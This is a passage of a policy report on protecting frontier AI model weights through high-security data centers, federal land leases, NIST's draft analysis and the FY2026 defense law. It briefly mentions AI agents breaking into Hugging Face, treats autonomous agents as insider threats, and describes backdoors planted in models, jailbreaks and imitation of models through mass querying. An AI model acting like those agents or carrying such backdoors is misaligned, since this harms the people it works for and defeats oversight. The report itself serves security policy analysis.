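Someone also asked whether construction workers and data center staff would have to pass through base security every day and undergo background checks. The Air Force replied that it would make every effort to "move the fence" so that they could reach the site without entering the base. They would have to meet the base's requirements only if the plot's location made this impossible. Staff at a data center in the middle of a base could therefore be more thoroughly checked than staff at one on the edge, solely because of its location.

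Moving a base's fence so that the data center sits outside it makes sense for both sides. The base has fewer strangers inside, and the developer can bring in thousands of workers without delays at the gate. But the data center is then a commercial building next to a base, and its workers don't go through the base's entry checks. Even those checks would not replace the background investigation for a clearance, which is much more thorough.

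If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force also wants first claim on its electricity during a grid outage. The base has to keep operating in an emergency, but the data center's alarms, cameras and locks would then need their own backup power, since an attacker might time a break-in for an outage.

Trump's July 2025 order covers Army land too, and it leaves the Army free to set stricter terms than the Air Force.

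### The Genesis Mission platform

The government has more control over the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a program Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The order directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data in the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test ideas and automate parts of research.

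The order mostly relies on existing security rules. The platform must meet the applicable requirements for classification, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity, and the department must vet outside users and collaborators. Classified nuclear data would trigger the rules for classified systems, but a model trained on open chemistry data could run under ordinary federal rules, however capable it was.

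These rules still go further than the Oak Ridge lease requirements, because they also cover the people who use the computers. At most national laboratories, the Energy Department owns the site and a contractor runs it under the department's rules. The government could also classify its own models on the platform, but it normally could not classify a private tenant's model in a nearby leased building.

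So far the money has gone to science projects rather than to a frontier model. According to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), nearly 300 projects received funding in July 2026. The largest single award was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, which is led by Idaho National Laboratory and uses AI to speed up nuclear energy deployment. That is less than RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model. The comparison is rough, since laboratories may get computing time on top of their grants, but awards of this size would not pay for a frontier training run. The platform is more likely to hold frontier weights if a company brings its own model, and the company's agreement with the department would then have to specify who protects them.

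### The dispute over public land

The department's case for using its land is mainly about electricity and speed. When it chose the four sites, it argued that they could support the grid, strengthen national security and lower energy costs, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. Paducah already has transmission lines, water, fiber and a long industrial history. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also presents the program as part of a race. On a February 2025 visit to Oak Ridge with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, he said the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project Two", according to Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure*.

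The Energy Department expects the Paducah campus to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. That is one permanent job for roughly every $167 million invested, so the long-term benefit to the area would have to come mostly from taxes, rent and power. The developers plan to build 2 gigawatts of gas plants for the 1.8-gigawatt campus and sell the surplus to the grid. This could lower local bills, but the surplus is only about 11 percent of the campus's demand and would shrink whenever a plant was down for repairs.

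Opponents object to the data centers' large demand for power and water and their effects on the environment and local customers. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national moratorium so that rules on pollution, cost and risk are in place before construction. Anderson and Roane counties, which include Oak Ridge, have adopted two-year moratoriums, but Pounds notes that these do not apply inside the city.

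A town that could refuse a data center on private land might have only a right to be consulted about one on federal land. According to the Energy Department's solicitation for the tract near the Oak Ridge laboratory, federal property inside the city is not subject to local zoning, although the department promised to coordinate with local governments. For the K-25 tract, however, the department expected developers to follow local industrial zoning, and several parties to an agreement on preserving Manhattan Project history would have had to consent.

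Developers must pay rent and build at their own expense, which is a good answer to the complaint that companies are getting public land for free. The Oak Ridge solicitation made payment to the government one of its two most important criteria. Some energy projects could get a federal loan for up to 80 percent of eligible costs, but the rules against double benefits may block the loan if the rent is below market value. The Paducah announcement does not state the rent, so it is hard to judge whether the public got a fair price.

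The government could make security a condition of leasing its land. It has little power to impose protection on a company that builds on private land, but as a landlord it can refuse to sign a lease. It could accept less rent in return for vetted staff, tested networks and an outside inspection before any frontier model weights arrived. Developers might then go elsewhere, as they could have under Biden's order. The Energy Department could still ask for these terms at Paducah, where the lease was incomplete in late August 2026, and at Savannah River, where talks were just beginning.

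## Two plans published by the Institute for Progress

In early 2025 Arnab Datta and Tim Fist proposed a national policy under which the government would lease land or speed up permits in return for better security. The Institute for Progress published their plan as the last part of a series on AI infrastructure. In August the think tank published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who had led RAND's work on model weights. Nevo wanted the government to find out how to build an SL5 data center, test the parts at small sites, and then own the full-scale data centers.

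### Special Compute Zones

A Special Compute Zone would be a region where the federal government helps companies quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on one task, such as training a model. Datta and Fist wrote that 5 gigawatts was about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. It is still almost five times the IT power of New Carlisle. They wanted the country to eventually have tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

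A zone could be on federal land, where local governments have less control, or near nuclear plants, retiring coal plants or good geothermal fields. The coal plants due to close by the end of 2029 could supply 35 gigawatts, enough for at most seven clusters.

The plan relies heavily on the Defense Production Act. One part of the act would let the president prioritize orders for gas turbines and transformers. Another allows federal loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which Datta and Fist think might let agencies waive environmental reviews and override local zoning. They acknowledge that this would break with current practice. They expect courts to defer to the government on national security, but if courts did not, lawsuits would cause the delays the plan is meant to prevent.

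In return, the builders, operators and users of the data centers would have to invest in enough security to stop the most sophisticated attackers. Including users is an improvement on the Oak Ridge solicitation, under which an AI laboratory that rented computing time might have had no agreement with the government.

### The market-failure argument

Datta and Fist argue that competition leads AI companies to spend less on security than the public would want. The whole country benefits if no foreign state can steal a powerful model, but a company that tries to keep out China's best hacking groups bears the cost alone and falls behind its rivals in the meantime.

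Nevo makes the same argument and adds that most of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the company. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it would have little commercial reason to look for the backdoor.

If a rule applied equally to every company, none would fall behind by following it. But if the companies wrote the rule, they would probably make it too weak, because they would not bear most of the harm from weak security. So the government has to set the level of security and either impose it or give companies a reason to accept it. Imposing it on every company would probably take an act of Congress. Datta and Fist limited themselves to actions the president could take alone, which helps explain why they offer companies something in return for accepting the required security.

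Anthropic fits the argument well, since it dropped its commitment to SL4 for fear of falling behind. OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it accepted great cost and delays to isolate its riskiest research. But it did so after a public failure, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. A theft of weights might never become public, so the pressure to prevent one is weaker.

Datta (2025) gave a different explanation in a May 2025 talk, *Compute in America*, saying that companies would love to build secure data centers but that doing so takes a lot of capital. This explanation has looked weaker since the American Security Project reported in June 2026 that more than $500 billion had gone into new AI data centers. Companies could evidently raise the money, so the main obstacle is more likely that they gain too little by spending it on security.

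### What faster permits are worth

Savings from cheap electricity would not pay for much security. Datta and Fist estimated that a data center using Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost about $550 per chip a year, or 5 percent as much.

A company whose chips sat idle for lack of power would lose much more than it could save on its electricity bill. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt cluster would cost about $190 billion, or almost $4 billion for each month of a four-year life. The loss from each idle month would be somewhat less than this, since buildings outlast chips.

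A rough calculation suggests that the trade could work. If strict security slows a company's work by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an illustration, the company loses about five months of work over four years. It still gains time overall if federal help gets the cluster running a year sooner. A 25 percent slowdown would cancel out that year. Nobody has run a frontier laboratory at SL5, so the real slowdown could be above or below 25 percent.

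But all this assumes that companies that refuse the security terms wait longer for permits, and the government gave up much of that leverage in July 2025. Datta and Fist had criticized Biden's order for doing too little about permits and equipment shortages, requiring clean power, and setting security terms that were too weak. Trump's July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, speeds up permits without requiring clean power or security measures, so a company can now get many of the benefits of a zone without agreeing to the security terms.

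Frontier developers asked for similar help. Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, also published in July 2025, called for faster environmental reviews, federal land as an alternative to private land, and help with transmission lines and grid connections. Anthropic expected to need a 5-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2028, the same size as the clusters in Datta and Fist's plan. The report's executive summary offered no security commitments.

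The government can still offer federal land in trade. Building there avoids state and local zoning, which Anthropic describes as one of the most common causes of failure for energy projects. But Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, point out that control of a federal site removes only one bottleneck. The developer still needs a lease, an environmental review, power, a grid connection and financing, and then has to build the data center. New Carlisle also reached about ten times the size of the largest clusters of early 2025 without a zone, so companies may need the government's help less than the plan assumes.

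This trade may also come too late for the first 5-gigawatt sites. Anthropic calculated that a large training site would need its preconstruction approvals by 2026 to operate by 2028. If the government first offered the trade in 2027, developers on that schedule would already have their permits.

Even if every company accepted the terms, some weights would remain exposed. No AI data center operating in late 2026 reaches the 5-gigawatt threshold, including those that hold today's frontier models. Companies would also copy finished weights to other data centers to serve customers, and Datta and Fist expected those data centers to be closer to users. The security terms would therefore have to cover both the zone and the weights wherever else a company kept them.

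The government would also need a way to enforce the terms after construction. A company gets its permit at the start but pays for security as long as the site operates, so it has less and less reason to comply. Datta and Fist cite the CHIPS and Science Act, under which the Commerce Department can take back money from chipmakers that break the terms of their funding. The government could recall a loan in the same way, but a threat to shut down a working $190 billion cluster would be hard to believe.

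An article in C3 News Mag also proposed Special Compute Zones on Energy Department land, but argued that getting power quickly should come before other priorities. Under that approach, companies could drop any security measure that caused a delay.

### The security standards for a zone

Datta and Fist name seven existing standards or programs that companies should follow:

| Standard | What it covers |
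|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 | Sensitive unclassified information at defense contractors that state hackers might target |
| "Optimal" level of the Zero Trust Maturity Model | Control of access to data, with automated monitoring and minimal permissions for each user |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified federal data |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework | Ways to write software with fewer security flaws |
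| NIST's AI addendum to that framework | Extra practices for powerful general-purpose models |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified information on contractors' computers |
| FIPS 140-3 | Hardware and software that encrypt data |

The zero-trust model comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. "Zero trust" means a system checks every access request, even one from a device already inside the network.

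None of the seven standards is for classified facilities. The list omits ICD 705, CNSSI 1253 and IL6, and nothing on it requires soundproof walls or a TEMPEST review. A company could meet all seven and still be well short of SL5, although the plan is meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

Datta and Fist would use secrecy rules only for environmental reviews. They suggest that agencies could withhold the reviews of classified projects from the public, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. They don't explain how a private data center would qualify as classified. It would be odd to classify a site's environmental review while protecting the model weights stored there under unclassified standards.

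The list is also imprecise, because Datta and Fist do not choose among the four levels of FIPS 140-3, the lowest of which requires no special protection against physical tampering. Certification would be another problem. CMMC and FedRAMP are meant for companies that work for the government, so a data center with no government customers might have no one to certify it. The plan also does not make anyone responsible for approving a site before it opens.

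Datta and Fist acknowledge that these standards are neither complete nor well suited to AI data centers. They want the government to make up for this by helping companies directly:

- Intelligence officers would advise companies on theft and sabotage, and the NSA would help define the threats that a design has to withstand.
- The Energy and Defense Departments would help design the data centers.
- A red team, meaning a group that tests security by attacking it, would use the most sophisticated known methods.
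- The FBI, intelligence agencies and other departments would screen staff and watch for insider threats.
- Agencies would track and guard shipments of equipment and inspect devices before they entered a data center.
- National laboratories and defense research agencies would work on better hardware security, including confidential computing for whole clusters.

This help is probably worth more than the seven standards, because companies can't buy most of it. A private security firm can test a network, but it doesn't have the NSA's knowledge of foreign attacks. But Datta and Fist don't say what would happen if a site failed a test. The red team would be much less useful if a company could ignore its findings.

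Fist later wrote a shorter version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. It replaces the named standards with a call to develop better security specifications quickly. This change is sensible because the old list fit the threat poorly, but companies could not judge whether the trade was worth making until someone had written the new specifications.

### Nevo's study, pilots and full-scale sites

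Nevo chose a much more demanding standard, SL5. He also wanted to protect AI systems from sabotage and malicious changes, while RAND's levels deal only with theft. In 2025 he judged that if the United States suddenly had to protect these systems against hostile states, it would be years away from being able to do so. He therefore proposed a two- to three-year program, led by the White House, to improve the security of hardware, software, staff and facilities.

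The facility plan depends on the rest of the program, because a secure building would not help much if its chips and software were easy to attack. Nevo wants the government to share technology for preventing tampering and controlling emissions, some of which it has withheld. Defense researchers would develop ways to prove that important software behaves as designed, and the Commerce Department would map supply chains down to individual components and shipping routes.

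The Defense and Energy Departments would carry out the feasibility study with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute. They would check whether any existing government or commercial facility could be upgraded to SL5, and work out detailed construction requirements, the legal authority for the project and ways to run the site.

The study would have to settle several questions that Nevo leaves open. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI, but Nevo does not mention ICD 705, so the study would have to decide which parts of it should apply to a server hall. It would also have to determine whether existing data centers could be upgraded, which could greatly affect the schedule. Harris and Harris had reported a preliminary view that existing data centers could not be made secure enough. If the study reached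 the same conclusion, the government would have to build from scratch.

The Defense or Energy Department would then fund or build small pilot facilities for running finished models. These would not support pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Engineers would use the pilots to test individual parts of SL5, train staff and fix design problems before anyone paid for a full-scale site.

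Running models for government clients is a good first use for such a facility. RAND's example output cap at SL4 would let a setup with a 2 TB model send out about 500 words a second, enough for about 120 people reading continuously. That might suit an intelligence office but not a public chatbot.

The pilots would also serve as emergency refuges. If a developer discovered after training that a model was critical to protect, it could move the weights into a pilot facility. Moving a few terabytes is easy, but the developer would also have to delete or secure every other copy and might have to withdraw the model from its customers. Nevo does not specify who could order this or who would compensate the company.

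A refuge also wouldn't help if the weights had already been stolen. They would have spent the whole training run, and perhaps months of testing after it, in a less secure building. The refuge would therefore be most useful if developers tested for dangerous abilities during training and moved the weights before release. It would not help with the next model, since the developer would have to pretrain that one somewhere else.

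If the pilots succeeded, the Defense or Energy Department would lead AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and specialized builders in constructing full-scale SL5 data centers. The military would provide physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Only vetted people needed to run the site could enter.

Nevo estimates that construction would cost tens of billions of dollars. New Carlisle, which has a capacity of about a gigawatt and lacks SL5 protection, cost an estimated $39.3 billion. Nevo's budget would therefore probably pay for no more than one or two gigawatts, far less than a single cluster in Datta and Fist's plan. If Anthropic is right that a frontier training run will need 5 gigawatts in 2028, the sites could protect and run the largest models but would be too small to train them.

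The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. It could therefore refuse to open an unsafe site, which no official could do at a private data center that followed RAND's benchmark.

Government ownership would not settle who controls the weights. If a company's model ran in a federal building, lawyers might disagree about whether the government controlled it enough to classify it. Competing companies might also have to share a site. A neutral operator would be safer than one that developed its own models, which would have a strong interest in its competitors' weights. Giving each company a separate sealed hall would also be safer. Nevo leaves these details to later work.

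### Optionality

Nevo calls his general approach "optionality". The government would develop the ability to protect AI systems at SL5 before deciding whether to use it. If a model later became important to national security, the country would already have suppliers, trained staff and tested designs, instead of starting the research during an emergency.

Nevo argues that creating this option does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right for the study and the research, which don't require companies to change how they work. The argument is less convincing for full-scale construction, because the sites would compete with commercial data centers for chips, electricians and electrical equipment. Anthropic estimated a wait of about three years for some grid components from US manufacturers.

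Leaving a data center unused would also be expensive. If a $40 billion site sat idle and its hardware lasted four years, it would lose up to $10 billion in value each year. The government could keep designs and trained people in reserve much more cheaply than a gigawatt of chips. Any full-scale site would probably need regular work, as Nevo proposes for the pilots.

Someone would also have to decide when to use the option. Nevo suggests the government could later require companies to adopt the new protections, give them incentives to do so, or leave the choice to them, but he sets no threshold for any of these.

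Under Trump's June 2026 order, the government uses a classified NSA test to decide which models it asks to see early. It could use the same test to decide which developers to ask to move their models' weights to a secure site. But the test measures only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model whose main danger was helping someone make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the test because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to check the result.

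### How the two plans differ

| | Special Compute Zones | A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private companies, on federal or other land | The federal government, with partners running the sites |
| Standard | Seven unclassified standards or programs, plus government help | SL5, with construction requirements to come from the study |
| Payer | Companies, with federal help to finance power plants | The government for most early work; no fixed split for full-scale sites |
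| Trigger | A company accepts help with permits or financing | Development starts now; wider use starts if AI becomes strategically important |
| First use | Training on clusters of at least 5 gigawatts | Running models at small pilot sites |

Datta and Fist give companies a reason to accept security requirements, but the standards they name are too weak for the attackers they have in mind. Nevo has a suitable standard but gives companies little reason to move their best models into a government building. The government could combine the plans by offering fast permits only to companies that agree to meet requirements developed through Nevo's study and pilots.

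Companies want permits immediately, but the pilots would take years to produce reliable designs. A company could agree to upgrade its data center later, but this would work only if upgrades were feasible. The feasibility study would show which features a builder had to include from the start, so it would be useful even to officials who preferred private ownership.

### Official steps by late 2026

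Federal agencies kept offering land while the White House avoided strict conditions. On November 30, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Army Opens Military Bases to Commercial AI Data Centers* that the Army was seeking proposals for nine installations. In September, the administration had announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference makes strict terms less likely, though it would not rule out a voluntary trade like Datta and Fist's.

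The administration came closer to Nevo's plan in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026. The memorandum gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to develop a roadmap for computing across the national security agencies. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money. The roadmap was due in early September, but the memorandum does not require the officials to publish it.

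These facilities could resemble Nevo's but would have a narrower purpose. The roadmap is meant to give national security agencies enough computing power. The memorandum does not mention emergency protection for a company's weights, set a security level, or name ICD 705, so the officials could choose anything from ordinary rules for classified computing to something close to SL5.

Another part of the memorandum covers much of the direct help that Datta and Fist wanted. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff, support security research and improve the protection of data centers. Companies can decline this help, and they don't have to meet a standard to get it. The NSA director and the Director of National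 Intelligence also had 120 days to submit testing methods, including ways to check whether high-security AI systems meet their requirements. Inspectors could eventually use those methods at an SL5 site.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) notes that the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. This is similar to the government work that Nevo planned for his pilots, and it could give staff useful experience. But it protects only the copies of the model weights on those networks, and a thief could still try to steal the same weights from a company's commercial data centers.

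## The AI Action Plan's high-security data centers and the standards that followed

The White House called for high-security AI data centers in July 2025, almost a year before Trump ordered a computing roadmap for the national security agencies. The call appears in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on the same day as Executive Order 14318, under the item "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". NIST has since started work on standards for such sites, and Congress has passed a law that could go further than the plan.

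### What the plan recommends

In its item on high-security data centers, the AI Action Plan argues that AI is already good at processing raw intelligence and may become far more capable, so agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers that run the models therefore have to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". These are roughly the attackers in RAND's definition of SL5, although the item doesn't mention a security level.

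The White House recommends two actions:

- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, should create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". They should work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centers such as the ones RAND runs.
- Agencies should make more use of classified computing for AI.

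The item has no deadline and no budget, and it leaves open who would own the data centers.

It is meant to protect the government's data where agencies run finished models. It doesn't cover the sites where companies train those models, so agencies could carry out both actions in full and a foreign state could still steal the weights of every model involved.

Leaving out the training sites also weakens the protection of the government's data. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model at a commercial training site, as Nevo feared, the agency that bought the model would install the backdoor inside its own secure facility and give the model access to its secrets. An air gap would make those secrets hard to extract, but the model could still produce bad analysis at a critical moment.

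For commercial data centers, the plan mostly offers faster permits and federal land. Its one clear security aim is to keep technology from foreign adversaries out of AI computing and the power and telecommunications systems that support it. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge solicitation, issued two months later, contained no general ban on such technology. The plan also calls for several agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, but it sets no standard for that either.

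### NIST's workshop

Breaking Defense read the plan as putting the Pentagon in charge of the new standards, but most of the public work so far has come from NIST. *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's May 2026 notice for an online workshop, cites the Action Plan's demand for standards. The workshop's organizers came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, CAISI and the Pentagon's supercomputing program.

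NIST's workshop agenda (2026) gives some idea of who is shaping the standards. An official from ODNI, which wrote ICD 705, had 15 minutes for opening remarks on July 22. Three people from the Pentagon program chaired sessions, but nobody from the Pentagon gave a talk. Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI was due to present a framework for AI data center security standards.

The other speakers on standards focused on very different attackers. RAND was scheduled to discuss a standard at SL3, the level for defending against crime syndicates and insiders. The SL5 Task Force, the private group behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, was scheduled to give two talks on its SL5 work, one of them on adapting ICD 705. The Action Plan's wording fits SL5, but NIST has not publicly chosen a level.

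The agenda listed nobody from the NSA, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though they may have contributed in other ways. A standard for frontier models would need the NSA's knowledge of foreign attacks, and developers would need to explain which rules they could accept.

### The July 2026 draft

NIST released the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) four days after the workshop, and a year and four days after the Action Plan.

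The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning access to the computers, their management, and the processing and storage of data. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, for which they give no date. Nearly everything ICD 705 regulates is in that second group, so the draft doesn't help much in deciding how far a data center should resemble a SCIF.

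Guo and Tomlinson start from the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST had already analyzed the threats to those machines and then written an overlay, which adapts a general security catalog to one kind of system. The July draft repeats the threat analysis for AI, and the security guidelines would come later.

The comparison is a sensible shortcut, since both kinds of machine link thousands of processors with very fast networks. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into the same four zones that NIST uses for a supercomputer:

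| Zone | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Computing | Chips train and run the models |
| Data storage | The site keeps training data and saved models |
| Access | Users and administrators connect, and requests and answers pass through a gateway |
| Management | Staff configure and monitor everything else |

The comparison is weakest for the access zone. A scientific supercomputer usually has a limited set of registered users, whereas a commercial AI service takes requests from millions of people and may also fetch outside documents to answer them. The draft notes that some high-security sites could limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but Guo and Tomlinson don't specify a limit. This leaves unresolved the question of output caps, which divided RAND's experts.

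Several of the threats in the draft would cause trouble for anyone trying to apply the rules for classified facilities:

- **Constant repairs.** In the largest AI data centers, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour. Someone has to replace it, so technicians and spare parts would keep passing through the secure perimeter.
- **Shared machines.** The customer, the model's owner and the data center's operator each need protection from the other two. If a chip's memory is not properly cleared, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left behind.
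- **Training across several sites.** Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together. An attacker could intercept that traffic. An air gap would have to enclose all the sites and the cables between them.
- **Management chips.** The small controllers that worried Harris and Harris can also change how a server starts up.
- **AI agents.** Guo and Tomlinson count agents that act on their own as insiders. ICD 704 has a procedure for investigating a person's background, but nothing comparable exists for a piece of software.
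- **Copying through the front door.** An attacker can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. The attacker never has to enter the building or touch the weights.

The recommendations are more general than the threats. Operators should log requests and answers, check every access attempt, require a person's approval before a new model goes into service, and use confidential computing, which RAND had recommended.

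This draft has no security levels and few exact requirements, so an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a data center. Guo and Tomlinson call it a foundation for later guidelines and acknowledge that established standards for AI data center security are still lacking.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from February 2026, had suggested a quicker route. The think tank would start with the controls that NIST already recommends for high-impact federal systems, then record where AI chips and management networks need something different. This could give companies a usable list of controls before NIST finishes its own guidelines. But it would not be enough against the attackers described in the Action Plan, because the NIST controls were written for unclassified systems. The think tank also found that, outside classified sites,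 data center standards rarely require enough protection against emanations. NIST would presumably have to address that in the project on buildings.

By law, NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree, and the data centers that the Action Plan intends for military and intelligence work would mostly be such systems. Trump's NSPM-12 reduced this problem in June 2026 by making NIST's standards the default minimum for those systems. But a threat analysis contains little that could serve as a minimum, so the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will still have to turn it into requirements.

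The draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, predicts that the draft will shape what others demand of AI data centers and advises companies to ask NIST for enough flexibility. If most comments come from companies following that advice, they will probably push the guidelines toward weaker requirements.

NIST took comments until September 25, 2026. It then had to revise the analysis, write the guidelines and address the building itself, so it was always unlikely to complete a standard by the end of 2026.

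### Classified computing for agencies

The plan's second action is easier because an agency can buy classified computing without waiting for a new standard. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies are one example. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes another, a project announced on July 30. CoreWeave, which rents chips to the largest AI laboratories, plans to run its cloud platform inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence agencies and the Pentagon.

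Leidos, a government contractor, will handle accreditation, the security design and cyber operations. Constantin writes that clearance, rather than chips, limits this business. The division of work makes sense because Leidos has experience with classified projects that a commercial cloud company lacks.

The customers are agencies that hold classified information, so they can sponsor the accreditation. CoreWeave could not get accreditation this way for a commercial customer that only wanted to protect its weights. The project could still produce evidence on how well ICD 705's rules about ducts, walls and escorts suit rooms full of AI chips.

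### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, does not direct any agency to set a security standard for model weights or for the data centers that hold them. In its statement of policy, the White House promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order's instructions cover other matters, such as defending government networks, finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

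The voluntary framework under the order was due by August 1, 2026. The agencies have not published it, so they may have agreed on security terms with developers in private. The order requires protections only for the government's early access to a model, including measures against insiders and leaks, which protect the developer from carelessness by the government.

The order also doesn't define "access". If officials only send questions to a model on the company's servers, the weights stay where they are, but if officials receive a copy of the weights, the government has another site to guard. The same question arises for the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that may get a model before its general release.

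In October, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners and proposed that NIST publish some. It also suggested that federally funded research centers check the government's assessments of models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. NIST could use such criteria to require partners to store any weights they receive at a particular security level. This small step would reach companies that have no federal lease or defense contract.

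The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety under Biden's 2023 order to AI security, which includes protecting AI from cyberattacks. However, Trump's order requires less site security than Biden's January 2025 order, whose lease terms would have covered model weights, though only on federal land.

### The fiscal 2026 defense act

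Congress has gone further than the White House, at least on paper. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defense policy law, took effect on December 18, 2025. The most important provision for weight security, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defense secretary to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to make contractors follow it.

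The framework must address risks including theft, tampering, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and insiders. It must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its rules should be stricter for systems that would do more harm if stolen or altered, so a frontier model would face stricter rules than a logistics tool.

For the top tier, Congress asked for protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". It also told the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC, which covers only unclassified information. The Pentagon would have to extend these frameworks considerably to give a private company's AI roughly the protection of a classified system without classifying the weights.

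Section 1513 covers physical security but does not specify a construction standard. The Pentagon could adopt parts of ICD 705 for the top tier or write its own rules.

The law could apply to commercial data centers because its definition of what must be protected explicitly includes model weights, along with source code, training data and details of the methods used. Read broadly, it would require a developer whose model the Pentagon runs on a classified network to also protect the copies of the weights at its commercial sites, which the Action Plan does not cover.

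There are several ways the Pentagon could end up with something narrower:

- The definition applies to systems that the Pentagon has "acquired". Lawyers could dispute whether this includes a model that officials only use through a subscription.
- A company is covered if its agreement with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting the AI. The rules might not reach a private host, such as Amazon at New Carlisle, unless the Pentagon required developers to pass them on.
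- The item on insiders refers to the Pentagon's own workforce. The Pentagon can go beyond the listed items, but Congress did not specifically ask it to vet a contractor's technicians.
- The secretary has to weigh the benefits of each requirement against its costs, including the cost of slowing down AI development.

The last point could matter most. If a company argues that SL5 measures would delay its next model by a year, the law requires the Pentagon to take that seriously. This is reasonable because the Pentagon also loses if it uses worse AI than its rivals. But the company knows far more than the Pentagon about how much a measure would slow it down, and it has an incentive to exaggerate the delay.

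The defense secretary has some bargaining power because AI companies want military contracts. But a company could refuse the terms and sell only to commercial customers, and section 1513 would then not protect its weights. The law leaves the Pentagon to work out how to fund the framework. Contractors would presumably try to recover their security costs through higher prices, so the Pentagon might end up paying for protection that also benefits a company's other customers.

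The law sets no date for the framework or the contract rules. Its only deadline is for an update to the congressional defense committees, which was due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The defense secretary doesn't have to publish that update. A separate provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for all AI that the Pentagon uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That policy must address unauthorized access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

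### SCIFs and shared models in the intelligence act

The part of the same law that covers the intelligence agencies required each agency to estimate, by June 16, 2026, the cost of making its SCIFs comply with ICD 705. By the same date, the Director of National Intelligence had to plan a shared system for tracking accreditations, including a way for companies to follow their own applications.

Both reports would help anyone planning an AI data center that needs accreditation. The estimates could show the cost of upgrading existing rooms, and a tracking system could reveal delays. However, a revision of ICD 705 is coming, so agencies may have based their estimates on rules that will soon change.

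Two other provisions affect the AI inside these buildings. Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* (2025), a summary by a company that sells technology to the government, says that intelligence agencies must share custom models and their weights with each other where feasible. This saves money but creates more copies to guard. Agencies must also apply testing standards to publicly available models on classified systems. The tests might catch a model that has been tampered with, but they could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

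### The NSA playbook

On June 11, 2025, four House members, two from each party, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting the most dangerous AI from theft by states and other well-funded attackers. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* reports that Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version.

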